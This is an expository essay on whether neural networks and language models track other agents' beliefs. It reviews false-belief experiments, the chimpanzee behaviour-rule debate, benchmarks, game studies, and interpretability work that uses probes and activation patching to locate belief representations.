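Biologists have improved their predictions of insect behaviour in the same way. Maynard Smith (1996) describes a model of digger wasps that predicted their behaviour badly because the researchers had assumed that a wasp knows whether another wasp is using its burrow. Observation showed that wasps don't know this, and the predictions became good once the model allowed for it. The researchers had to account for the information the wasp lacked, but they didn't need to assume that it believed it was alone.

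### A network trained to predict simulated agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a network, ToMnet, to test the argument. It learned to predict the actions of simulated agents from their observed behaviour on a small grid. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, another summarised the current episode, and a third combined the two summaries into a prediction.

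In the experiment on false beliefs, each agent could see only the five-by-five squares around it. It had to reach a first target and then go to its favourite object. In one episode out of ten, the objects swapped places when the agent reached the target. An agent close enough to see the swap changed course, while one too far away headed to where its favourite object had been. ToMnet saw the whole grid, so it was in the position of a child who has watched Anne move Sally's marble.

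ToMnet was given no information about what the agents believed, but it correctly predicted that nearby swaps would change an agent's next move much more than distant ones. However, the predicted boundary between the two was less sharp than the real one, and ToMnet overestimated the effect of swaps that the agent could not see.

The pattern also appeared when Rabinowitz and colleagues removed all swaps from the training data, so ToMnet cannot simply have memorised how agents respond to them. They concluded that a representational theory of mind can arise just from observing competent agents. Their result does not establish this, because ToMnet may instead have learned that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next move, which is true of short-sighted agents whether or not a swap occurs. In a further experiment, ToMnet learned to predict the agents' beliefs about where objects were,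 but its training data included the agents' own reports of those beliefs.

A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), however, attributes the success of a variant, ToMnet-N, on a false-belief test mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. This objection is weaker against the original, which passed without having seen such scenarios.

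If representing beliefs helps with prediction, a network that explicitly learns to represent them should predict behaviour better. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) compares two networks, one of which also learned to predict other agents' beliefs. That network predicted behaviour better, but its advantage peaked in the middle of the learning curve at less than two percentage points (69.45% against 67.57%). Explicit belief tracking may therefore help a network learn from limited experience, though a network without it nearly catches up.

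### When false-belief answers appear in training

Researchers can track the same pressure in a language model if its developers have published copies saved during training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) does this for two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, using 192 short passages built from twelve scenarios. In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while David is out or while he watches. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word.

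Neither model size nor the amount of training data was enough alone. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance even with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model was trained on 4 trillion tokens and did no better. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. By then they had been trained on orders of magnitude more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. They may have needed so much partly because the reward is small when averaged over the training text. A reduction of 0.72 bits in the prediction loss on one word comes to less than 0.004 bits per word in a 200-word story, and most text contains no such story.

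Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used the same passages and dated the first success earlier, after 12.5% of OLMo 2's training data. Grammar came much sooner, after 0.05%. (They describe this as 25 times sooner, but the percentages imply 250 times, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Their results at the end of pretraining show how much depends on the final sentence:

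| Did David see the move? | Final sentence | 7B correct | 13B correct | 32B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | "goes to get" | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| No | "thinks" | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Yes | "goes to get" | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Yes | "thinks" | 69% | 19% | 35% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model almost always answers correctly when David missed the move, but it also usually chooses the garage when he watched Marta carry the wine to the fridge. The word itself pushes the answer towards the wine's old location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues confirmed this by steering a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They measured the average difference in activations between passages ending in "thinks" and passages ending in "goes to get", then added it to the "goes to get" passages. The model then did better when David had missed the move and worse when he had seen it.

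We would expect this from the argument about cues. People tend to say "David thinks" when David may be wrong and "David knows" when he is right, so a model can predict text better by associating "thinks" with error. But the cue does not explain every result in the table. With the ending "goes to get", the largest model chose the garage in 83% of the passages where David missed the move and in only 25% of those where he saw it. It was clearly using the information about what he saw, whether or not it represented this as a belief.

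Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found that "thinks" also makes human readers more likely to attribute a false belief, by an amount within the range they measured in language models. What David saw had a larger effect on people than on any of the 41 models tested, and only 14 of the models showed a reliable effect. People answered correctly on 82.7% of the passages, and the best models on 74.5%.

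The most revealing errors concern Marta, who moved the wine to the fridge herself and so must know it is there. When Rivière and colleagues ended the passage with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model still favoured the garage. It favoured the garage more strongly when David had missed the move, although his ignorance has nothing to do with what Marta knows. The model may have learned something about false beliefs, but it did not reliably assign them to the right person.

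Other results from the same model fit better with an understanding of the story. It learned to report where the wine was at the beginning and end, and who had moved it, before it did well on questions about belief. That order makes sense because a reader needs those facts to work out what David believes. But when asked who had first put the wine away, the model tended to name Marta instead of David. Rivière and colleagues suggest that it may have overlapping sensitivities rather than a unified ability to reason about minds. They caution against extending their conclusions to models they didn't test, which include all the leading commercial ones.

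### Are people harder to predict than other AI systems?

Language models increasingly deal with other AI systems as well as with people, and the AI systems may be at least as hard to predict. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so a model has seen far more evidence of how people behave. An AI system that picks its words partly at random is also unpredictable to that extent, like the searcher with the coin. On the other hand, a model could in principle predict a copy of itself by working out what it would do, which doesn't help with a person who reasons differently.

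None of the studies described here compares the two. Trott and colleagues did measure how well language models account for human answers to their passages. The probabilities from the best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, explained 26% of the variation. It's hard to say how much of the rest a better model could explain. The 613 participants read one passage each, or about three answers per passage, so chance differences between readers probably account for some of it. The researchers also took the probabilities from the model's own completions of the stories and did not ask it to predict what people would say.

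A fair comparison would have the same model predict people and AI systems making the same choices, and measure its prediction error for each in bits. It would also need repeated choices from each player in the same situation, to estimate how much of the behaviour is random. Otherwise a high error for people could mean that they have beliefs and plans the model fails to track, or only that their choices are inconsistent. Tests of models' assumptions about human and AI opponents in games don't measure this error, because a model can predict different behaviour from people and machines and be wrong about both.

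## Behaviour rules and attributed mental states

A predictor can learn that people who were out of the room when an object was moved will look for it in the old place, without representing what anybody believes. Animal researchers have argued over this problem for decades. An animal can't observe what another animal sees or knows, only where it stands, which way it faces and what it does next. So whenever an experimenter concludes that a chimpanzee knows what its rival sees, a sceptic can answer that the chimpanzee has learned a rule about where the rival stands and which way it faces. A sceptic can make the same objection about any language model that passes the Sally test.

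### A rule for every success

In an experiment by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food in one of two cups between them. The subordinate was given a head start. It often went for the food if only it had watched the hiding, and did so less often if the dominant had watched too. In one control, both animals watched the food go into a cup, and sometimes only the subordinate then saw it moved to the other cup, much as Anne moves Sally's marble. In another, one dominant watched the hiding but a different one came through the door.

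Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, cover all of this with one rule. A dominant chimpanzee will probably go after food if the chimpanzee was present and facing the food when it was put in its current place, and probably won't otherwise. The rule refers to presence and orientation but not to seeing or knowing.

According to the "behavioural abstraction hypothesis", chimpanzees group behaviour into abstract categories such as "threat display", predict what usually follows, and adjust their own behaviour. Its proponents argue that a chimpanzee that infers "he knows" from "he was facing the food" must already have noticed that he was facing the food. The mentalistic explanation therefore contains the behavioural one plus an extra step, and unless that step explains something further, the simpler behavioural explanation is enough.

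Critics argue that adding controls doesn't help, because every control has to show the subject something observable, and a rule about what the subject observes predicts the same choice. Penn and Povinelli (2007) went further in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess … a ‘theory of mind’*, claiming that the usual kind of experiment cannot provide evidence of mental-state attribution even in principle. The philosopher Marta Halina (2015), who replied to them, notes how strong this claim is.

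### One variable or twenty rules

Those who think chimpanzees attribute mental states reply that behaviour rules multiply as cues and predictions are added. Suppose Sally can miss her marble being moved in five ways: she leaves the room, falls asleep, turns her back, wears a blindfold or is absorbed in a phone call. Her ignorance matters to four predictions: where she looks, what she tells a friend who asks, whether the empty basket surprises her, and whether she thanks Anne for a hint. Linking each cue to each prediction separately takes $5 \times 4 = 20$ rules. Linking all five cues to a single variable, "Sally doesn't know", and that variable to all four predictions takes $5 + 4 = 9$ links. A sixth way of missing the move would add four rules to the first approach but only one link to the second.

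The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) cites Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers, who counted at least nine separate rules that Penn and Povinelli needed to explain the chimpanzee experiments done up to that time. Later experiments would require more rules.

Povinelli and Vonk, however, accept that chimpanzees have variables between what they observe and what they do, and a category of behaviour can be such a variable. "Was present and facing" could produce all four predictions as simply as "knows". The count is therefore an argument only against a sceptic who proposes a long list of unconnected rules.

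But sleeping, wearing a blindfold and talking on the phone look different, and the common factor here is that Sally doesn't find out what happened. As more varied cues feed the variable and more predictions depend on it, there is less difference between a "category of behaviour" and an attribution of ignorance. The causal-role standard defines a state only by what it does, so by that standard the difference eventually disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related complaint by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, that some sceptics seem to want an ability that doesn't depend on observable cues at all, and that people would fail this test too because they also infer thoughts from how others behave.

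Simplicity alone can't show whether a subject has one shared variable or separate rules. A chimpanzee's brain can easily hold nine rules, and a network with billions of parameters might hold twenty thousand just as easily. The number of rules is more useful for predicting how a subject will learn. If a subject learns a new sign of ignorance by watching where people look, a shared variable should let it immediately predict what those people will say and what will surprise them, whereas a subject with separate rules would have to learn each of these separately.

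### A bucket nobody has worn before

Povinelli and Vonk thought an experiment could address the problem. They adapted a proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes that relies on the subject's own experience. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue one. With the red one over her head she sees nothing, but with the blue one she can still see. Later she sees people with these buckets over their heads for the first time, one in red and one in blue, and can beg for food from either. She has never seen how people in blue buckets behave, so if she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she isn't following a rule about their behaviour.

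The test works only if the cue is arbitrary, so that the subject can infer nothing about sight from the colour itself, and if she has never watched anyone else behave in connection with it. An earlier experiment by Povinelli and colleagues let chimpanzees experience opaque buckets and then choose between a person with a bucket over her head and a person holding one on her shoulder. The chimpanzees showed no preference. Even a preference might have reflected only what they had learned from everyday life about how people with covered faces behave.

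Experimenters have since run similar tests with chimpanzees in 2015, using coloured boxes, and with ravens in 2016, using peepholes. Both tests reported positive results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others’ visual access* reported a negative result. The positive results haven't ended the dispute. The philosopher Kristin Andrews had objected early on that a subject might learn from its own experience what one can *do* while wearing a given pair of goggles, and expect others to be able to do the same. The subject would then be using a rule about ability rather than about seeing.

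If Andrews is right, the bucket test rules out the possibility that the subject is following a behaviour rule learned by watching others, but it does not rule out behaviour rules altogether. Rules learned by watching others are also the easiest kind for a language model to acquire.

### Tracking belief without the concept of belief

So far the dispute has been between two options, mere generalisation about behaviour and a full theory of mind. Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly’s “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?”*, calls this a false alternative, and several theorists have tried to describe what lies between the two.

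The best-known attempt is by Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*. They ask what someone could represent that would let her track other people's beliefs, including false ones, without representing them as beliefs. Their main device is the "registration", a record that links an agent, an object and a location. When Sally looks at the marble in the basket, an observer records that Sally has registered the marble there. When Anne moves the marble without Sally seeing, the record does not change. The observer expects Sally to act as though the marble were where she last registered it, and so predicts she will go to the basket.

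Unlike the rule about leaving the room, a registration belongs to a particular agent, so Anne's differs from Sally's, and it persists while the facts change. It can also support several predictions, such as where the agent will search and whether they will look surprised. These properties meet much of the causal-role standard.

A registration only connects an agent to an object, whereas a belief represents the object under a description. Suppose Marta pours the wine into a bottle labelled "vinegar" while David is out, and David later sees that bottle on the shelf. He has seen the wine, but he doesn't know that it is the wine. An observer who only tracks registrations would expect him to go to the shelf when he wants wine, while an observer who understands his belief would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that registrations don't combine into nested attributions such as "David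 thinks that Marta knows".

Butterfill and Apperly use the term "signature limits" for such failures, which distinguish one kind of system from the other. Low, Apperly and colleagues use them in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* to argue that people have both an efficient system that tracks belief-like states, shared by infants, children and adults, and a flexible system that develops later and handles beliefs proper. If they are right, even an adult who predicts Sally correctly may be using the simpler system, so a machine's correct prediction doesn't prove that it has the flexible one.

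### When the subject reads text

A chimpanzee never directly observes another animal's seeing, but a story given to a language model may state that Sally "did not see" the move. A model could learn to name the old location after those words, just as it could after "left the room". This rule would contain a mental-state word but still only link words to other words, so it wouldn't be enough to show that the model attributes a mental state to Sally. A model that does so would treat "did not see", "was asleep" and "had a blindfold on" as bearing on the same thing about her, and that one thing would affect everything the model predicts about her.

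The bucket test also needs replacing, because a model trained only on text has no experience of wearing a bucket, and its training text probably describes every ordinary obstacle to sight. An experimenter could write a story about an invented obstacle, such as "dral glass", which lets light pass from north to south but not the other way. Suppose Anne moves the marble on the north side of a dral pane while Sally stands on the south side. Light from the marble reaches Sally, so she should look in the new place. If Anne moves it on the south side while Sally stands on the north, Sally misses the move and should look in the old place. The story never mentions seeing or knowing, and no training text describes how people behave around dral glass. The training text may describe one-way mirrors, but the model still has to infer who is on which side and where Sally will look.

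Povinelli and Vonk also suspected that human theory of mind evolved on top of an older system for categorising behaviour that people share with chimpanzees. If so, chimpanzees would naturally do many of the things that people take as signs of mind-reading, without any mind-reading. The same caution applies even more strongly to language models, because developers train them on text by people who do attribute mental states. We should therefore expect these models to produce sentences that sound like attributions, whatever the underlying mechanism.

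### Passes, failures and a comparison with people

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models passed false-belief tests and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. Within weeks, Tomer Ullman replied that the models failed after trivial changes to the stories, such as making the bag labelled "chocolate" transparent. Natalie Shapira and colleagues compared the models to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's cues. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave models and people the same set of tests and found that GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs, though this did not show how it reached its answers.

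Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, object to the tests on other grounds. Before people can reason about somebody's beliefs, they have to decide whether to consider them at all, and how deeply. The reader of a Sally story doesn't have to make that decision, so the remaining task is close to a logic puzzle. To check this, the researchers asked models how many levels of belief were involved in questions from two difficult false-belief tests. GPT-3.5 struggled, but GPT-4o was nearly perfect, so its difficulty with those tests must come from something other than judging how many levels of belief are involved.

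A test in which the decision is already made can also fail to detect that a model considers beliefs too readily. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model described earlier tended to attribute a false belief to David after the word "thinks", even if he had watched the wine being moved. Tests that contain only false-belief stories would mark those answers as correct.

### Forty-one models on new stories

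Trott and colleagues designed their 2026 study to avoid some of these problems. The stories about David, Marta and others were written for an earlier experiment rather than taken from published tests, and half of them described true beliefs. The 41 models came from five open-weight families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. The models averaged only 56.4% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two locations.

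They mainly wanted to know how much of people's performance the statistics of language could explain. For each model, they tried to predict the human participants' answers from the probabilities the model gave to the two locations, then added whether the character had seen the move. Adding this fact improved the prediction for all 41 models, so no model's probabilities captured everything that people had taken from the story.

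These models had learned the effect of the word "thinks" about as well as people, but not the effect of what somebody saw. This fits the sceptic's view, since a word is the sort of cue that a rule learned from text would use. Language statistics could still explain the second effect, because another kind of model might extract more from the same text.

Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, which is roughly the gap between people and the best model, which had 13 billion parameters. But larger models did not close that gap. The researchers tried seven from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families, and the best reached 73.4%, about a point below the 13-billion-parameter model. All seven did respond reliably to what the character had seen, unlike most of the original 41. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models, and the models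 they did test chose the next word without first writing out any reasoning.

### Right answers with the wrong beliefs

A model that attributes beliefs should be able to do more than say where a character will look for an object. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked models to list what every character in a story believes. In its example, a variant of the Sally story, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but gets wrong what Bob believes about *Alice's* belief. Bob missed the move, so he should think that Alice still believes the ball is in the box.

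The benchmark uses 895 short stories and 22,343 statements of fact and belief. In one task, models extracted these statements from a story. Their F1 score combines the share of extracted statements that match the reference list with the share of the reference list that the model extracted. In another task, models received the statements and labelled each in seven ways, including whether it was true, how the character had come to believe it and who else had access to the information. The ten models included GPT-5, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and open models from four other families.

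Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best extraction score, 61.63, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled most accurately, at 85.95%. Models extracted plain story facts more reliably than beliefs. Any answer about Sally depends on knowing who had access to the information, but in the labelling task all ten models scored below their own averages on this, between 56% and 75%.

Bawatneh and colleagues also compared extraction with ordinary questions about the same stories. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B came second of nine on extraction but last on the questions, with 53.95%, which they take as a sign that the two tests measure different things. But this evidence depends heavily on Gemma. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.40 for all nine models but 0.81 without Gemma. Individual stories provide better evidence. In some, the researchers found that a model answered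 every question correctly but still credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while the character was absent.

The extraction scores need careful interpretation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and it scored 72.88 against human annotators on 21 stories. GPT-5 judged which statements matched. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with human judges less often, the scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The best model's F1 of 61.63 therefore doesn't mean that it missed about two in five beliefs. The labelling scores don't depend on the judge, but any mistakes in the reference labels affect them.

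A sceptic can also object that a list of beliefs is still only text. A model might use one set of rules to answer questions and another to write lists, or it might track a belief it fails to list. The benchmark does, however, check whether several outputs about the same character agree, which a single question cannot do.

### Opponents that keep track

Questions about stories also don't require a model to act. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash in two repeated games and compared them with 251 people. Their 2,099 "agents" were repeated runs of these four models, so the large sample doesn't represent a large variety of minds.

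In the inspection game, the player is an employee who works or shirks, and a computer opponent is an employer who inspects or doesn't. Over 150 rounds, the employer tracked how often the employee worked and adjusted to it, while also considering what the employee might expect. People earned about 27 cents per round on the models' scale, and GPT-5's 26.6 was not significantly different. The other models did much worse until the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own:

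| Model | Cents per round, normal prompt | Cents per round, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

Sohail and colleagues credit the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent. That is plausible for GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek and Gemini also earned far more while predicting the employer no better than chance. A simpler explanation fits their results. With the normal prompt, DeepSeek shirked in nearly 99% of rounds, which makes an employee easy to catch. Having to predict first broke this habit, and across the groups in the study, players who changed their choice more often earned more.

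The researchers then fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the choices. In one, the player only learns which actions are rewarded. In another, the player also tracks how often the opponent makes each choice. A third, "influence play", adds how the player's own choices affect the opponent's. Influence play fitted people's and GPT-5's choices best. It also fitted Gemini's best when Gemini predicted first, even though Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the player has an accurate picture of the opponent. A player can use a behavioural regularity such as "when I shirk, inspections go up" without attributing an expectation to the employer.

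GPT-5's performance in rock-paper-scissors is harder to dismiss. The opponents were programs that reasoned at a fixed depth of level 0, 1 or 2, with each higher level responding to the one below. GPT-5 earned more than people did against every level. As the opponent's depth increased, people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse, while GPT-5 improved. The researchers also estimated the depth at which each player was responding, and by that measure only GPT-5 clearly adapted to all three opponents.

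The comparison favoured GPT-5 in some respects. It had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, whereas people had three seconds and relied on memory. The estimated depths are also less informative than they look. The researchers excluded 45% of rounds because no estimate was dominant, and players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher in any group. Sohail and colleagues say that choices alone can't reveal the mechanism behind them. In a closed model such as GPT-5, nobody outside the company can inspect that mechanism.

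### What would embarrass each side

A sceptic can fairly claim that none of these results requires a variable for what somebody believes. Single words shift the open models' answers, correct answers coexist with wrong beliefs, and better play sometimes comes without better predictions. A defender can fairly reply that the rule explaining all the successes keeps getting longer, since it has to cover new stories in which only what David saw has changed, and three opponents that call for different play. The defender can add that people make some of the same mistakes, getting about one in six of Trott and colleagues' passages wrong, and nobody concludes from this that people lack a theory of mind.

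If a model encountered Dral glass for the first time and correctly predicted where Sally looks, what she tells a friend and whether the empty basket surprises her, that would challenge the sceptic more than another high score. Its mistakes would be even stronger evidence than its successes if all three predictions went wrong together whenever it misjudged which side of the glass Sally was on, because the sceptic would have to explain why supposedly separate rules fail at the same time.

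The defender should worry about the opposite pattern. A model might answer questions about ordinary false-belief stories almost perfectly, and its answers to control questions might show that it understands that glass is see-through. In the glass version, it might still predict that Sally will look in the basket, yet deny that she would be surprised to find it empty. If it did this regularly, its correct answers about where she looks would be very unlikely to come from attributing a belief to her.

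A model could also pass with the glass but fail with the wine in the vinegar bottle, predicting that David will go to the shelf even though it understands that he can't tell what the bottle contains. Butterfill and Apperly's registrations would explain both results, whereas a list of separate rules would not explain the pass and a concept of belief would not explain the failure.

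## Representations of other agents' beliefs inside language models

Since 2024, several groups have used probes and interventions on open models to look for internal states that represent what somebody else believes, mostly using short stories like the one about Sally.

### What a representation of someone's belief must do

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a language model's internal state counts as its own belief. People's bets can reveal their beliefs. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money, but researchers can read every number it computes, change any of them, and restart it with no memory of the last attempt.

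Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mark that separates sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. They set four standards: the mark should be accurate, it should be coherent across related sentences, it should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it when generating text. A mark can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

These standards need some changes when the belief is someone else's. In the story where Marta moves David's wine to the fridge, a state that represents David's belief has to carry the relevant information, so it should differ depending on whether he saw the move, even though the wine is in the fridge either way. The model has to use the state, so changing it should change what the model says about David but not what it says about the wine. The state must also be able to misrepresent what David believes, and when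 it does, the model's predictions about where he will look and what he will tell a guest should both be wrong. Finally, the state should generalise to other people, objects and wordings.

### Reading Noor's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether a language model internally represents a character's beliefs. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the output of each attention head, a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to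 predict whether Noor believed it.

Many attention heads could be used to predict whether the statement was true. For most heads, predictions of whether Noor believed it were no better than chance, but predictions from a group in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate on stories held back from training. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for LLaVA-Next-Video, which also processes video.

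The probes were linear, so they could only add up evidence. Whether Noor believes the statement depends on both whether it is true and whether she saw the swap. If she saw the swap, she believes the statement when it is true, and if she missed it, she believes the statement when it is false. A linear probe can't work this out from two separate signals, so the model must already have combined them to some extent. But a large network may compute many combinations that it never uses, so the result doesn't show that the model uses this one.

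Zhu and colleagues therefore steered the most informative heads while two models answered questions from BigToM, a collection of such stories. Each question had two options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about what the character believes.

| Model and direction of steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
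| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, "the character believes this and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek 7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek 7B, random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek 7B, "the character believes this and it is false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

A probe had found a direction in Mistral for "the character believes this", but steering the model along it had no useful effect on its answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger representation of the facts masked its effect.

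The combined direction did better. The last column matters most because a model that tracks Noor's belief has to answer the two versions differently. Mistral nearly doubled its score in that column. DeepSeek did much better on false beliefs, but it got both versions right no more often than with random steering, so its improvement is weaker evidence.

The directions also generalised a little. Zhu and colleagues applied the combined direction they had found with questions about belief to questions about what the character would do. Mistral then got both versions right in 33% of cases instead of 26%, and DeepSeek in 37% instead of 31%. When the models had to infer a belief from an action, Mistral's score rose from 16% to 22%, while DeepSeek's did not improve.

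### How a model looks up what Carla believes

Steering shows that a state affects the model's answer, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at that answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

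According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second. At the word "coffee", the model stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks reach the end of the prompt. Attention matches these copies with the marks stored earlier and retrieves "second drink". A further match then uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each such match a lookback. In each one, a copied mark locates information that stays where it was stored until it is needed.

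They tested this by patching, which means running the model on two stories and copying some activations from one run into the other. The copied activations came from a story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. When they copied the activations at the final token from after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by that point the activations carried the word itself. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this answer because Carla's drink came first in the story that supplied the activations, so they carried "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

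This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because a model that merely associated Carla with coffee would be unlikely to answer "beer". The state can also be wrong in the required sense. When the researchers gave the model a mistaken record of which drink to look up, the model gave the answer that matched it.

In other stories, a sentence in the prompt says whether Bob can observe Carla's actions. If he can't, the right answer to what he believes is in her cup is "unknown". Replacing the activations at that sentence with those from a story in which he can see her made the model name the drink. This worked in layers 10 to 23, while the same replacement at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither replacement worked alone but both together did, as one would expect if the model has to match a mark at the sentence with a copy of it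 at the later tokens.

### Bookkeeping or attribution?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still call it bookkeeping, because the same steps that connect a person, a container and a drink could also be used to answer who filled what. Prakash and colleagues build on earlier research into how models keep track of objects and their properties. Their prompt also gave the model the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. And because Bob and Carla fill different containers, nobody in these stories has a false belief; Bob, for example, is either right about a drink or has no belief about it.

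The patching experiments answer the objection that the model has memorised stories or relies on loose associations between words, but they don't show that the model needs anything like a concept of belief.

But the objection works only if bookkeeping can't also be attribution. Butterfill and Apperly's registrations are just records too, yet they can track beliefs because each belongs to one agent. The model comes close to this, since information about Carla's cup affects the answer about Bob only if he could see her. It matters more that an agent's record stays the same when the facts change without the agent knowing. The story of Bob and Carla can't test that, but Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears with BigToM, whose stories include false beliefs.

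Their choice of cases limits how far the result extends. They analysed only stories where the model answered correctly, and only three models, which all exceeded 80% accuracy both with and without statements about who could see whom. The other two were Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Most of the other models they tried, especially the smaller ones, couldn't do the task consistently.

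### Keeping Anna's belief apart from the facts

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested language models on stories in which a character's belief conflicts with the facts. For example, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. The model then completes a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what colour the cup actually is. Both colours appear in the text in random order, so a model can't succeed by repeating the only colour or the last one. The main experiments used the pretrained versions of Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

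To test whether the model stores the colour Anna believes (blue) separately from the real colour (red), the researchers searched for a small set of directions in the activations that determined the colour in the answer, which they called a "value slot". Swapping only that part between two stories made the model give the other story's colour. A slot found with questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 85% to 95% of the effect it had on questions about belief. The slot therefore holds "blue" or "red" without distinguishing what Anna believes from what is true.

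The distinction between belief and reality appears at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a "router". They took this component from a separate text about someone's belief, which concerned another object in a third colour, and put it into a prompt that the model would otherwise have completed with the cup's real colour. The model then always gave the colour the cup was believed to be, never the third colour, so the component determined which colour to report without supplying one. A matching component for reality had the reverse effect. Using either component in place of the other achieved at most 28% of the correct component's effect, just below the 30% limit the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo.

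Patching can make a model do something it doesn't normally do, so the researchers checked by removing each component from an otherwise ordinary run. Without the belief component, OLMo-2-7B's correct answers about beliefs fell from 95.6% to zero. Without the reality component, its correct answers about reality fell from 100% to 2.2%. Removing random directions made almost no difference. The model therefore relies on these components, rather than their merely containing readable information.

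The same study shows that a probe alone can be misleading. At the word for the colour, a probe identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. Yet the value slot at that word affected both kinds of answer almost equally. The model may use the information for something, but a researcher who relied only on the probe would have placed the distinction in the wrong component.

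One weakness in the evidence is that inserting the belief component into a question already about belief partly disrupted the Qwen models' answers, when it should have changed nothing. Steele and colleagues attribute this to slightly unnatural activations in the text they copied from.

### Beliefs the text does not state

A model can easily report that Anna thinks the cup is blue if the text has just said so. Steele and colleagues therefore also used stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them, so the model has to infer what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Changing which painter she saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases.

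Despite this difference, stated and inferred beliefs used much the same slot. In the pretrained models, a slot found using one kind of belief also controlled the other, with 74% to 97% of the original effect. This sharing fits the causal-role sense, but there would be no reason to expect it if the models used a list of separate rules.

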